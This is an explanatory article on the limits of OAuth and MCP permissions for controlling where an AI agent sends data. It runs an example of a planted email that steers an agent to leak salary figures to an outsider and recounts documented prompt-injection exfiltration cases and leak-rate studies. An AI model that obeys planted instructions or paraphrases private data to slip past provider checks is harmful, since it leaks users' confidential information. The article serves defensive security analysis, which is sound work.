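# Why a single tool provider cannot enforce information-flow policies across an AI agent's tools

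## What do OAuth permissions cover, and what is an information-flow policy?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and makes calls to outside services for a user. A user might connect one agent to a document store, a mailbox and a calendar, each from a different company. Each company, or provider, decides for itself which calls to accept, usually through OAuth 2.0. This 2012 standard lets a user give a program limited access to an account at another service without sharing the password.

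An information-flow policy is a rule about where data, and anything derived from it, may go after it has been read. An example is "Only Alice and Priya may learn the figures in this file." OAuth permissions do not contain such rules, and a provider that checks only the calls it receives cannot enforce one across an agent's other tools.

For example, Alice has connected her agent to a document service and a mail service from different companies. The document service holds a salary file that only Alice and her colleague Priya may read. Alice asks the agent to look up Priya's latest email about the pay review, summarise the salary file and send Priya the summary. Alice's inbox also holds an email from a stranger, which contains an instruction for any AI agent reading it to send the summary to Mallory, an outsider. The document service is the source, where the data comes from, and the mail service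 is the sink, through which the data leaves.

### One OAuth grant, step by step

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. In the example, Alice is the resource owner. The client is the program that runs her agent, holds its access tokens and passes data between tools. The authorization server issues those tokens after Alice consents, and the resource server is the API that receives calls and carries them out. The document provider runs both servers.

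1. The client sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, together with the client's own identifier and the scope it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "read files".
2. The authorization server logs Alice in and asks whether she agrees. Her password goes to the provider and never to the client.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a single-use authorization code. The standard recommends that the code expire within ten minutes.
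4. The client presents the code to the authorization server, which checks it and returns an access token. The token is a string that stands for a scope and a lifetime, and often for an audience as well, meaning the server that is supposed to accept it. The scope can be narrower than the one the client asked for.
5. The client calls the API ("fetch the salary file") with the token attached.
6. The resource server checks that the token is genuine, current and broad enough for the call, and returns the file.

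OAuth does not control what a client does with data after receiving it. In Hardt's example, a printing service gets permission to fetch a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. The token lets the service fetch the photos, but the user has to trust the printing company not to keep them or post them somewhere afterwards. This gap was tolerable when the client was ordinary software with fixed behaviour, but an agent's behaviour depends partly on the text it reads.

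Scopes also give only coarse control over the call itself. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, separate the operator (make a transfer) from the operands (100 dollars, to Bob) and note that a scope covers only the operator. They simulated calls that kept the permitted operator but changed the amount or the recipient, and every call passed the scope check. This result is nearly true by definition, since a scope that does not mention recipients gives no basis for rejecting one. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a permission include specific values. Sharma and colleagues object that the user would then have to approve each call separately, and that some values do not exist yet when the user consents. For example, a permission cannot state "a quarter of my balance" as a number before the bank has returned the balance.

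For Alice, this means that one "send mail" scope covers messages to both Priya and Mallory. The mail service receives the recipient's address, but the scope gives it no reason to treat one address differently from another. Sharma and colleagues go further and describe all calls within a scope as indistinguishable to the server, which is an overstatement if read literally.

### Who sees what

Alice repeats the grant process for the mail service. The two providers and the client then have very different views of what happens.

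| Party | What reaches it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Document authorization server | Alice's login and consent, the client's identity, the scopes it requests | The content of API calls; anything about the mail service |
| Document resource server | Each call for a file, the token with it, the file it returns | What the client does with the file |
| Mail authorization server | Alice's login and consent, the client's identity, the scopes it requests | The content of API calls; anything about the document service |
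| Mail resource server | Requests to read the inbox, and each outgoing message with its recipient | Where the text of the message came from |
| Client | Both tokens, the file, the emails, every output of the model | Nothing that passes between the two services |

The authorization server and resource server inside each provider are less strictly separated than the table suggests. Hardt leaves the interaction between them outside the standard, so a provider can combine the information they hold. A single authorization server may also issue tokens for several resource servers, so a company offering both documents and mail could see much more. But Alice's two services belong to different companies, and OAuth gives them no way to communicate with each other.

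### How one agent comes to hold several tokens

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers the tools, such as "read file" or "send message". The AI company Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year.

MCP takes its authorization rules from OAuth 2.1, a draft update to OAuth. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an MCP server acts as the resource server. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and tools that run locally usually take their credentials from the machine they run on. If a remote server requires a token, the client first calls it without one and gets back an error that points to the authorization server. The client then goes through the grant described above. Alice's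 client does this once for documents and once for mail, and ends up with two unrelated tokens.

A client can also gain permissions as it works. If its token lacks the scope for a call, the server can return an error that names the missing scope, and the client can ask Alice to approve a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. Under the protocol, clients should request only the scopes they need, but each client is left to keep track of the scopes it has accumulated.

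MCP has several rules that keep the connections separate. The client must name the target server both when it asks for consent and when it asks for the token, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. The security considerations in Model Context Protocol (2026) add that this binding works only where the authorization server supports it. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids a client to reuse its registration credentials with a different authorization server. These measures stop the document service from replaying Alice's document token at her mail service, but they don't restrict where the salary figures can go, because the figures are not in the token.

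The isolation extends to the conversation between Alice and her agent. One design principle on Model Context Protocol's architecture page is that servers should not read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. (On that page, "host" means the program that runs the agent, and "client" means a connector inside it, one for each server. Here "client" means the whole program.) The full history stays with the client, which also controls everything that passes from one server to another. The design deliberately limits what providers see, and for good reason, because Alice presumably does not want her mail company to receive a running record of what she does with her documents.

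The stranger's email exploits this arrangement through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, in the hope that the model will follow them. Prompt injection works because language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, as a post about tool annotations on the Model Context Protocol blog explains. The post cites a demonstration in which the planted text was in the description of a calendar event, and the agent had both a calendar tool and a tool for running code.

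The same post uses the software developer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Alice's agent has all three. The document service supplies the private data, and the mail service supplies the other two, since strangers can write to her inbox and the agent can send from it. Alice created the combination when she connected the second tool; neither provider chose it. The post therefore treats risk as a property of the session, not of any one server.

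### Access control and flow control

Computer security researchers separated these two problems long before AI agents existed. In 1976, Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access control mechanisms "control immediate access to objects without taking into account information flow paths". Access control determines whether a program may read a file now. Flow control also determines whether the file's contents may later reach another file or person, perhaps after several steps and in altered form. A related paper, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* by Denning and Denning, addressed the confinement problem, which is how to make sure that a program's supposedly harmless output does not depend on its secret input.

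Denning's model has only a few parts. Every object, such as a file, a variable or a user, has a security class. A flow relation, written A → B, means that information in class A may flow into class B. A combining operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. If a program computes a value from objects *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and puts it into *b*, the step is secure only if

class(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*).

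The relation has to be transitive. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, the policy must also allow copying *a* directly into *c*. Otherwise, a program could get around a ban on the direct copy by going through *b*. The salary summary is such an intermediate copy. It is in the client's memory, separate from the file, but the file's rule must still apply to it.

Denning also distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones. In an explicit flow, a program copies data to a destination or computes a result from it and puts that there. In an implicit flow, the destination reveals something about the data because the program used the data to decide what to do. Suppose the planted email had asked the agent to send Mallory a blank message if anyone in the file earns more than 200,000. The message would contain no salary data, but Mallory would learn from receiving it that someone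 earns more than 200,000.

Access control can enforce a flow policy under one arrangement, which Denning describes in two systems of the period. Each running program gets a clearance. It may read only from objects whose information may flow to that clearance, and write only to objects that may receive information at that clearance. A program that can read a secret file therefore cannot write to a public one, whatever it does in between. This works because one mechanism controls both reading and writing. In Alice's case, the document provider controls reading and the mail provider controls writing.

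### Labels and reader sets

A system that applies a flow policy has to track which rule belongs to which piece of data. It usually does this with labels, which are tags that stay with the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies Denning's approach to agents, using two kinds of label: a confidentiality label for who may read the data, and an integrity label for how far its origin can be trusted.

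The simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret". A reader set is more informative, because it lists the people allowed to read the item. The salary file has the reader set {Alice, Priya}. For data that draws on several items, the combining operator is set intersection. If A, B and C may read one item, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both. The reason is that A was never allowed to see the second item and D was never allowed to see the first, while the combination might reveal either. In general,

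readers(*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ).

Reader sets can therefore only shrink as data is combined. Suppose Alice's agent also consulted a hiring plan that only Alice and a third colleague, Ben, may read. A summary based on the salary file and the hiring plan would have the reader set {Alice}, so the agent could no longer send it to Priya, even though she may read the whole salary file. The restriction is needed because Priya has no right to the hiring plan, and nobody can easily tell how much of it ended up in the summary.

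The confidentiality check on an outgoing message requires every recipient to be in the reader set of the message's contents. The salary file's reader set is {Alice, Priya}, so the agent may send a summary of that file alone to Priya but not to Mallory.

This check limits the damage from prompt injection but, as Costa and colleagues note, does not stop it. The stranger's email could instead tell the agent to send Priya a summary with the wrong figures, and the check would let the message through because Priya is a permitted reader. Catching that requires the integrity label. In the simple version, this label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted input is also untrusted. A second rule then allows a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if nothing untrusted influenced it.

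In its simplest form, the second rule would also block the summary Alice asked for. Once the model has read the planted email, everything it produces counts as untrusted, including a legitimate message to Priya. Much of the design work in systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which track labels inside the agent's own software, is meant to prevent this.

The integrity label is also useful when Alice wants to send data to someone outside its reader set, such as an outside auditor who needs the salary summary. Deliberately allowing this is called declassification. Reader sets alone can't distinguish the auditor from Mallory, since neither is on the list. The integrity label can, because the instruction to include the auditor came from Alice, while the instruction to include Mallory came from a stranger's email.

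## Why can a provider not tell an allowed flow from a forbidden one?

Confidentiality and integrity labels record where data has been. A provider receives a call without that history, so it has to accept or refuse the call based only on what has reached its own servers. If a legitimate task and a leak produce the same calls at that provider, any rule it applies will either allow both or block both.

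### The argument

A trace is the full sequence of events in a task, including every call to every provider and every step inside the client, such as the model writing a summary. Each provider observes only part of it. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) describes such a partial view as a projection, which erases every event the observer cannot see. For a given provider, view(*t*) is what remains of trace *t*, namely the calls the provider has received, in order, with their tokens, contents and arrival times.

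A flow policy classifies each trace as allowed or forbidden. For the salary file, a trace is forbidden if the agent sends anyone except Alice or Priya a message that draws on the file. The provider wants a rule that accepts every call in the allowed traces and refuses at least one call in each forbidden trace.

Suppose there is an allowed trace *a* and a forbidden trace *f* with view(*a*) = view(*f*). Then no such rule exists. The proof takes four steps:

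1. A rule is a function *d*. Its input is the list of calls the provider has received so far, and its output is "accept" or "refuse".
2. Because view(*a*) = view(*f*), the provider receives the same calls *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ in the same order in both traces.
3. When *c*ₖ arrives, the input to *d* is (*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) in both traces, so the output is the same.
4. If *d* accepts every call in *a*, it accepts every call in *f*, and the leak goes through. If *d* refuses a call in *f*, it refuses the same call in *a*.

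A provider that refuses some calls at random still refuses with the same probability in both traces, so a rule that is certain to stop *f* is also certain to stop *a*. A more sophisticated rule, such as a large language model in place of *d*, doesn't help either, because it would still receive the same input in both traces.

The proof is nearly trivial. The result matters only if such pairs of traces occur in ordinary use, and Alice's task provides one for each service.

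| Provider | Allowed trace | Forbidden trace | What the provider observes in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document service | The agent reads the salary file, summarises it and sends the summary to Priya | The agent reads the salary file, summarises it and sends the summary to Mallory | One read of the salary file |
| Mail service | Alice types figures from a public survey, and the agent sends them to Mallory | The agent takes the same figures from the salary file and sends them to Mallory | One message to Mallory, with the same text |

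### At the source

Alice asked for a summary of the salary file, so the agent reads the file at her request and with a valid token, whether or not it later follows the instruction in the stranger's email. The attack changes only what happens after the document service returns the file.

The document service also has to answer before the agent has sent anything. Schneider's 2000 paper *Enforceable Security Policies* studied mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor cannot base a decision on steps the program has yet to take. So even a live feed of everything Alice's agent had done up to that moment would not show the document service what the agent would do next. Once the service has returned the file, the agent may never make another call that the service could refuse.

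Suppose the document service receives 1,000 reads that it cannot tell apart, and 10 of them lead to a leak. If it refuses 100 at random, on average it stops one leak and blocks 99 legitimate reads. That ratio stays the same however many it refuses. To stop all 10 leaks, it has to refuse all 1,000 reads, including the 990 legitimate ones.

### At the sink

The mail service is better placed, because it receives the recipient's address and the text. But suppose Mallory runs a recruitment agency that Alice sometimes deals with, so a message to Mallory is normal. On Monday, Alice reads in a published survey that senior analysts earn between 62,000 and 70,000, and she types that range into a request for the agent to send it to Mallory. On Tuesday, the planted instruction makes the agent look up the range for Alice's own team in the salary file and send it to Mallory. The two ranges happen to be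 the same, and the agent words the message the same way, so the mail service receives the same address and text on both days. Only Tuesday's message reveals what the team earns, and Mallory knows that it does because Mallory wrote the instruction.

A table of nine names with nine salaries is unlikely to come from a public survey, but the mail service can't be certain that it came from the salary file, because it has no information about what the file contains. Ricker and Rudie treat an observer's knowledge in terms of possible worlds, meaning all the situations that fit what the observer has seen. In one such world the table comes from the file, and in another Alice invented it for a training exercise. Because the second is possible, a rule that blocks the table will sometimes block legitimate mail. It is also improbable, so the mail service can reasonably assume that the table came from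 the file. Certainty is therefore impossible at the sink, but there is more room for a good guess there than at the source.

An attacker can make a forbidden flow harder to detect by choosing what the message contains. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for checking agents' actions before they take effect, points out that a model may summarise or paraphrase what it has read, or embed it in unrelated content, before sending it on. That makes the text's origin hard to trace. A message containing only a number has many innocent explanations. The blank message that tells Mallory someone earns more than 200,000 gives the mail service no text to examine.

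### Do finer OAuth permissions help?

The proof still applies to most of the obvious improvements to a permission system. An improvement avoids the proof only if it gives the provider different views of the allowed and forbidden traces, or makes the forbidden trace impossible without affecting the allowed one.

With finer scopes, the document service could replace "read files" with "read the salary file". This would protect Alice's other files, but the read of the salary file belongs to both traces. The mail service could offer a scope for "send to colleagues only", which would stop the message to Mallory but would also stop Alice from sending Mallory the survey figures. Schneider describes this trade-off in general terms. A stricter policy enforces the intended one but may also forbid harmless executions, up to the extreme of forbidding everything.

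Sharma and colleagues argue that refining scopes fails even at the narrower job of matching a permission to a task, and they call the mismatch structural. A call has several arguments, so the number of possible scopes multiplies with each one, and the provider has to divide amounts of money into arbitrary ranges. A limit of 500 dollars lets the agent pay 499 when the user asked for 100. If the provider instead asks users to confirm every call, Sharma and colleagues expect them to tire of it and turn on automatic approval.

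Their critique concerns what a call contains, but the flow problem remains even after a permission has fixed every argument. A permission to send one particular message to one particular person still does not specify where the text came from. Sharma and colleagues' own design also needs this information, because a server must check how a value arose as well as what it is. In their design, services sign the values they return, which gives each server more information and no longer relies on scopes.

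#### Rich Authorization Requests

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) defines the extension that lets a permission include specific values, which the client puts in a parameter called `authorization_details`. In an example from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, the client asks to pay 123.50 euros to "Merchant A" at a stated bank account.

For Alice's mail, a comparable permission might name Priya as the only recipient. In this task, that would block the message to Mallory. It would no longer control the flow of information once Alice also had a reason to write to Mallory, because a permission that names Mallory covers both the survey figures and the salary figures. The common fields in an IETF (2022) draft of the extension describe the server, the kinds of action, the kinds of data, a particular resource and the level of privilege.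 These fields all concern the resource the client is requesting, and none records which other services the client has used.

Providers can define their own fields, so one might add the text of the message and have Alice approve the exact words before they are sent. That could stop the leak, but only because Alice knows where her figures came from and reads carefully. A provider could also add a field for the origin of the text, with values such as "typed by the user", but the client would have to fill it in and the mail service could not check it. A client that can fill it in correctly, even after the model has read a planted email, is already tracking flows and could block the message itself.

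#### Audience-bound and short-lived tokens

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, lets a client name the resource it wants a token for. Like MCP's rule on naming the target server, this can stop a token from working elsewhere, but it doesn't restrict where the salary figures go, because the client holds them in its memory.

Short token lifetimes have a similar weakness. A document token that expires after five minutes limits how many files a hijacked agent can fetch, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking a file it has already fetched. The whole leak may take a few seconds.

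#### A provider that remembers

The proof already assumes that the provider's rule takes into account every call the provider has ever received, but that history doesn't include calls sent to other providers.

Schneider illustrates the policy "no Send after FileRead" with a small automaton, a machine with a few states and rules for moving between them. It starts in a state meaning "no file read yet". A file read moves it to a second state, in which it rejects any attempt to send. One monitor that observes both kinds of event can enforce the policy with a single bit of memory. If each of Alice's providers runs its own copy of the automaton, the document service's copy moves to the second state but never receives a send to reject. The mail service's copy receives no file reads, so it stays in the first state and accepts every message.

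Errico's specification includes a similar, more recent rule that uses a record of the session so far to block email to outside addresses after the agent has accessed personal data. Errico also notes that approval prompts built by individual tool providers give the organisation running the agent no unified view of what it does. Tool metadata doesn't provide that view either. A label on an email search tool can describe what the tool does, but as the Model Context Protocol post on tool annotations notes, it can't show which other tools the agent has.

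### Several providers that cannot talk to each other

The document service and the mail service might be able to enforce the policy together if both applied strict rules, even without exchanging information. Control theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s for factories and communication networks.

*Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) studies systems in which local controllers, called supervisors, must together enforce a global constraint. Each supervisor can observe some events and block some events. *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) restates the rule for combining their decisions, which is that an event goes ahead unless at least one supervisor blocks it. Supervisors that permit exactly the legal behaviour exist if and only if that behaviour has two properties.

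The first condition, controllability, requires that an event nobody can block never turns a legal sequence into an illegal one. Alice's case meets this condition. No provider can stop the model from writing a summary inside the client, but writing it breaks no rule. The breach happens when the message is sent, and the mail service can refuse to send any message.

The second property is co-observability. Roughly, whenever an event would break the rules, at least one supervisor able to block it must be able to tell from its own view that blocking is right. If only one supervisor can block the event, that supervisor's view has to be enough. For an event σ that only the mail service can block, the condition is:

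if *s* and *s*″ look the same to the mail service, *s* is legal, *s*σ is possible and *s*″σ is legal, then *s*σ must be legal too.

Here *s*σ means the sequence *s* followed by σ. Let σ be sending the pay range to Mallory, *s* be "the agent reads the salary file and extracts the range", and *s*″ be "Alice types the range from the survey". Neither sequence involves the mail service, so it cannot distinguish them. Sending after *s*″ is legal, while sending after *s* is possible but illegal. The condition therefore fails, so no pair of rules can permit exactly the legal behaviour.

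Adding more providers doesn't help, because a calendar or payroll service can't block a message at the mail service. Each provider can block flows through its own service, but has too little information to distinguish allowed flows from forbidden ones.

The providers can still agree on rules stricter than the policy, but the theory offers no single best compromise. Ricker and Rudie note that behaviour that fails the test has no unique largest part that passes it. Alice's example shows why. In one arrangement, the document service refuses all reads of the salary file and the mail service accepts everything. In another, the document service allows the reads and the mail service refuses all mail to outsiders. Each arrangement permits work that the other forbids, but rules that permitted everything in both would allow the read and the message, and therefore the leak. Somebody has to choose which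 work to give up, and each company would presumably prefer that the other refuse requests.

The usual remedy in this literature is to let supervisors communicate. In *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, Komenda and Masopust (2015) have supervisors pass events to each other, so that each observes more and co-observability holds by construction. This would only partly help Alice's providers. If the document service reported its reads, the mail service could tell a session with a salary read from one without. But if Alice read the salary file and also typed in the survey figures during the same session, the two providers together would know that a read and a message took place, but not which figures went into the message. The client puts the figures into the message, and neither provider can observe that step.

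### Why even a complete log can leave the question open

The proof above used a policy that a reader with the full trace could check. Non-interference, the stricter ideal in computer security, is that nothing secret users do and nothing secret data contains should affect what an outsider can observe. A single trace cannot show whether a system meets this standard.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain the difference. They call a policy a trace property if each trace either satisfies it or breaks it on its own. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is such a policy, since anyone with the log can look for a read followed by a write. Non-interference compares runs with each other. In the version they formalise, if *T* is the set of all traces a system can produce, then

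for every *t* in *T* there must be a *t*′ in *T* with no secret inputs and with outside(*t*′) = outside(*t*),

where outside(*t*) is everything an outsider takes part in or observes. Take away the secret inputs, and the outsider's experience has to remain possible. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy on whole sets of traces a hyperproperty. Every information-flow policy they examined turned out to be one, though they stop short of a general claim because no definition of such policies has won universal acceptance.

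Even a complete log from the client and both providers could not show whether the blank message to Mallory leaked anything from the salary file. It would show that the agent read the file and then sent the message. If the agent would have sent it whatever the file contained, perhaps to test an address, Mallory learned nothing. If the agent would have sent it only on finding a salary above 200,000, Mallory learned that the file contains one. The log is the same in both cases because it doesn't record what the agent would have done with a different file.

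Blocking a message can create a leak. Suppose Mallory gets a routine message every Friday, and a filter holds it back only in weeks when the file contains a salary above 200,000. Mallory can then infer from a missing message that the file contains such a salary. Refusing more calls can never violate a rule such as "no Send after FileRead", but it can violate non-interference, because that policy depends on which runs remain possible.

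This second limit applies to everyone, including the client. Schneider shows that no mechanism that only watches a program run can enforce exactly the absence of information flow. Mechanisms of this kind that are said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter policy, so they also block some harmless actions. A client that tracks labels can make the same trade-off, for instance by treating everything the model writes after reading the file as derived from it. The client can at least apply this stricter policy because it observes the read, the model's output and the outgoing message. The providers in Alice's case do not observe enough of these events to do so.

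### Where the argument stops

The proof requires an allowed trace and a forbidden trace that look the same to the provider. If leaks tend to look different from ordinary work, a provider can catch many of them. In the example of 1,000 reads, hijacked agents might often fetch files at odd hours or in large batches. A detector might then flag 8 of the 10 leaks and 50 of the 990 legitimate reads (these numbers are also invented). The provider now blocks about six legitimate reads for each leak it stops, down from 99, which a company with sensitive files might gladly accept. But two leaks still get through, and an attacker who knows about the detector can wait for the user to request the file, as happens to Alice, so that the read looks normal.

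The argument is also weaker when a provider can tell from the content where it came from. If the document service had planted a unique string in the salary file, and the mail service knew to look for it, it could tell a verbatim copy from text that Alice had typed. A paraphrase would drop the string, so the mail service could no longer tell the difference.

A company that runs both the document service and the mail service can combine its logs to enforce "no outside mail after reading the salary file", which Alice's two separate providers cannot do. But it still doesn't see how the client composed the message, so it would have to either block the survey figures along with the salary figures or compare the texts and guess.

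## What can a provider still prevent by itself?

In May 2025, GitHub, which hosts software projects, was both the source and the destination of a data leak. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the leak, a demonstration on an account with one public repository (a project's store of files) and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so the researchers opened one containing planted instructions. The account's owner then asked an agent, connected through GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

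GitHub received every call in this chain, and it could have stopped this leak by limiting the agent to one repository per session, if it could tell which calls belong to one session. Invariant Labs recommends this rule and enforces it in its Guardrails product. The rule compares the repository names in successive calls, which GitHub's server receives. However, it would also prevent an agent from copying a bug fix from one project to another, and it would not stop private code from leaving through a mail tool. GitHub cannot enforce an exact flow policy, because it does not observe how the agent composes the pull request. Invariant Labs' conclusion that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem with changes to its servers is therefore right for an exact policy but too strong for the one-repository rule.

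### Leaks between companies

Data has also crossed between companies. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the AI assistant in Superhuman, a mail program. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form. The data left through an image link. Superhuman allowed its pages to load images from the domain that hosts Google Forms, and a form on that domain stores data included in the image request.

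TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports a second case. The security firm Check Point had ChatGPT read a victim's Gmail through a connection the victim had authorised. ChatGPT's software then left the text in an internal OpenAI service for installing software packages, where a different ChatGPT account could retrieve it. OpenAI has since closed that path.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) also built such chains from ordinary MCP servers. They planted instructions on a web page that got an agent to read a Slack channel's history and send it out through Instantly, an email marketing service. In another test, an agent sent project data from Linear out through Monday.com, a competing project tracker.

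The calls in each case determine roughly what each log would contain.

| Leak | Log at the source | Log at the sink | Who handled both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The owner's token reads private repositories | The same account opens a pull request on a public repository | GitHub and the client |
| Superhuman | Superhuman reads a customer's mail | A Google Form receives a submission | Superhuman |
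| ChatGPT and Gmail | ChatGPT reads mail through an authorised connection | A package service stores some text | OpenAI |
| Slack to Instantly | An agent reads a channel's history | An agent creates a mail campaign | The client |

In the last three rows, the source's log contains little of use beyond an authorised read. The sinks' logs vary more in how much they reveal. Text from someone's mailbox looks out of place in a package service, so OpenAI might have noticed it there, but a form submission or a new mail campaign is routine. Superhuman and OpenAI, which ran the agents, also closed these two routes.

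### How often do tools combine into a leak path?

Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,360 published MCP servers with 12,230 tools. They looked for the three capabilities of the "lethal trifecta": reading outside content, reading private data and sending data out. Testing in a real client confirmed at least one of the three in 1,062 tools on 370 servers. Only two servers had all three. Reviewing one server at a time would therefore find almost no complete leak paths, although the individual capabilities are common.

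They then assembled ten chains of three tools and ran each chain ten times, with a client that ran every call without asking the user. Nine of the chains combined tools from different servers. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and all but one of the chains leaked at least once. The exception combined web scraping, work plans and a music collection, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tools were too unrelated for the model to link. In a separate test of a single chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually complied. These models date from 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the number of available paths does not depend on the model.

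A census of published servers does not show which ones people install together. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports how many servers developers run, but gives no figure for risky combinations. Snyk, which sells security tools, found at least one MCP server on 50.8% of the developers' machines it scanned, and among those developers the top 1% ran 13 or more. Thirteen servers picked at random from Zhao and colleagues' census would include all three capabilities about a third of the time, and three servers about 1% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real users don't pick at random. The census probably also undercounts, since about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily get.

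Sensitive data can cross between tools without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) gave five models routine tasks in workspaces seeded with fake credentials. When the task was to write a summary, report or script that did not need the credentials, the agent still carried one across a boundary, or took a similarly risky step after reading one, in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. The boundaries were between tools and storage locations, such as a browser and a local file, and not necessarily between companies. The detector mostly looked for exact copies of the credentials or of long fragments, so it would have missed a paraphrase of other sensitive material.

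### Measures at the source

#### Narrower grants

The simplest protection is to give the agent access to less data. If the owner in the GitHub case had issued a token for only the public repository, GitHub would have refused the private reads, whatever instructions the planted issue contained. This guarantee covers everything outside the grant and does not depend on the model, the client or the other tools. Rewording cannot get around it, because the agent never receives the data. The guarantee does not cover files inside the grant, such as Alice's salary file.

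The permissions granted to an agent can also block one route for leaking data. GitHub offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable, according to the Model Context Protocol post on tool annotations. In that mode, the agent could not have opened the pull request, but it could still have read the private repositories and passed their contents to another company's tool.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much narrower grants help once a model has gone astray. An ordinary comparison would run the agent once with broad credentials and again with narrow ones. But the model might ask to delete a file in one run and to read it in the other, so the results would mix the effect of the credentials with chance. Hagverdiyev used what he calls paired replay:

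1. A model receives a task, such as summarising a report, and fetches the content it needs. That content includes a planted instruction.
2. The model chooses its next request. The test software records the action, the resource and the arguments.
3. The software resets the simulated service and submits the identical request under four authorization schemes.

The first scheme used a broad token that was valid for the task but did not limit actions or resources. The other three allowed only the actions and resources the task required. One used a plain scoped token, another also tied the token to a cryptographic key held by the client, and the last consulted a separate policy program.

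The experiment covered five small, locally run models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After reading the planted content, the models made 6,374 valid requests or decisions, including 2,054 requests outside the task's scope. The service executed 1,649 of these out-of-scope requests under the broad token, and the rest failed for other reasons. It executed none under any of the three scoped schemes, and it refused no request that the task permitted. The client key and the policy program made no difference to this result.

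Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a working scope check should produce a result of zero. He also supplied the correct scope for every task in advance, whereas in practice someone has to infer it from the user's request. So the experiment is better evidence about what broad tokens let through than about how well scoping would work in ordinary use. In a smaller test on six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, 11 attacks succeeded in 24 runs with broad credentials and none in 24 runs with scoped ones. However, the model completed only five or six of the users' tasks in each set of runs.

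The experiment says much less about flows, because of how it counts harm. For a request *q*,

harm(*q*) = 1 if *q* is outside the task's scope and the service executes it, and 0 otherwise.

A request inside the scope therefore counts as harmless whatever data it carries. If Alice's agent sent Mallory the summary under a "send mail" scope, the experiment would record no harm, because the recipient is only an argument. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that scopes of this kind cannot detect every leak through a request's arguments, and that such cases may need data-flow controls. The zero result is good evidence that a scoped token would have stopped the private reads at GitHub, but it doesn't show that Alice's summary would stay away from Mallory.

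#### Refusal and redaction

A document service can refuse to give a particular file to any agent. The contents then cannot leak through an agent that relies on that service, unless a copy exists elsewhere. Alice would have to summarise the file herself. Refusal makes sense for material that agents rarely need, such as account recovery codes.

Redaction is less drastic. The service removes or blurs part of the file before returning it, and whatever it removed cannot leave the client later. This works well for credentials. In Li and colleagues' tasks that asked only for a summary or report, the agent didn't need the raw credentials, so removing them at the source would have prevented those leaks with little downside. Redaction would break the tasks that told the agent to copy everything.

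Salaries are harder to redact, because the sensitive part is what Alice wants summarised. The document service could return averages in place of individual figures, but a few averages can reveal an individual figure. Suppose the average for nine people is 70,000, and after a tenth person joins it is 72,000. The newcomer earns

10 × 72,000 − 9 × 70,000 = 90,000.

A provider that checks each answer separately would not notice that two averages together can reveal one person's salary. To prevent this, it would have to track past answers and refuse some combinations, and even then an agent could get the refused average from another source.

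#### Limiting a read to what the audience may see

Okta, which sells identity and access software, proposes checking the audience before the agent reads anything. Its example, which it takes from an OpenID Foundation paper, is a chief financial officer's agent in a Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget. The agent has the officer's permissions, so it fetches the executive salary schedules and answers in front of everyone. Under Okta's proposal, the agent would get a token only for data that every member of the channel may see. In the notation of reader sets, the service allows a read of file *x* only if

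audience ⊆ readers(*x*).

A provider can run the confidentiality check before the agent reads a file, rather than when the agent sends a message. A forbidden file then never reaches the client, so the model has nothing to paraphrase.

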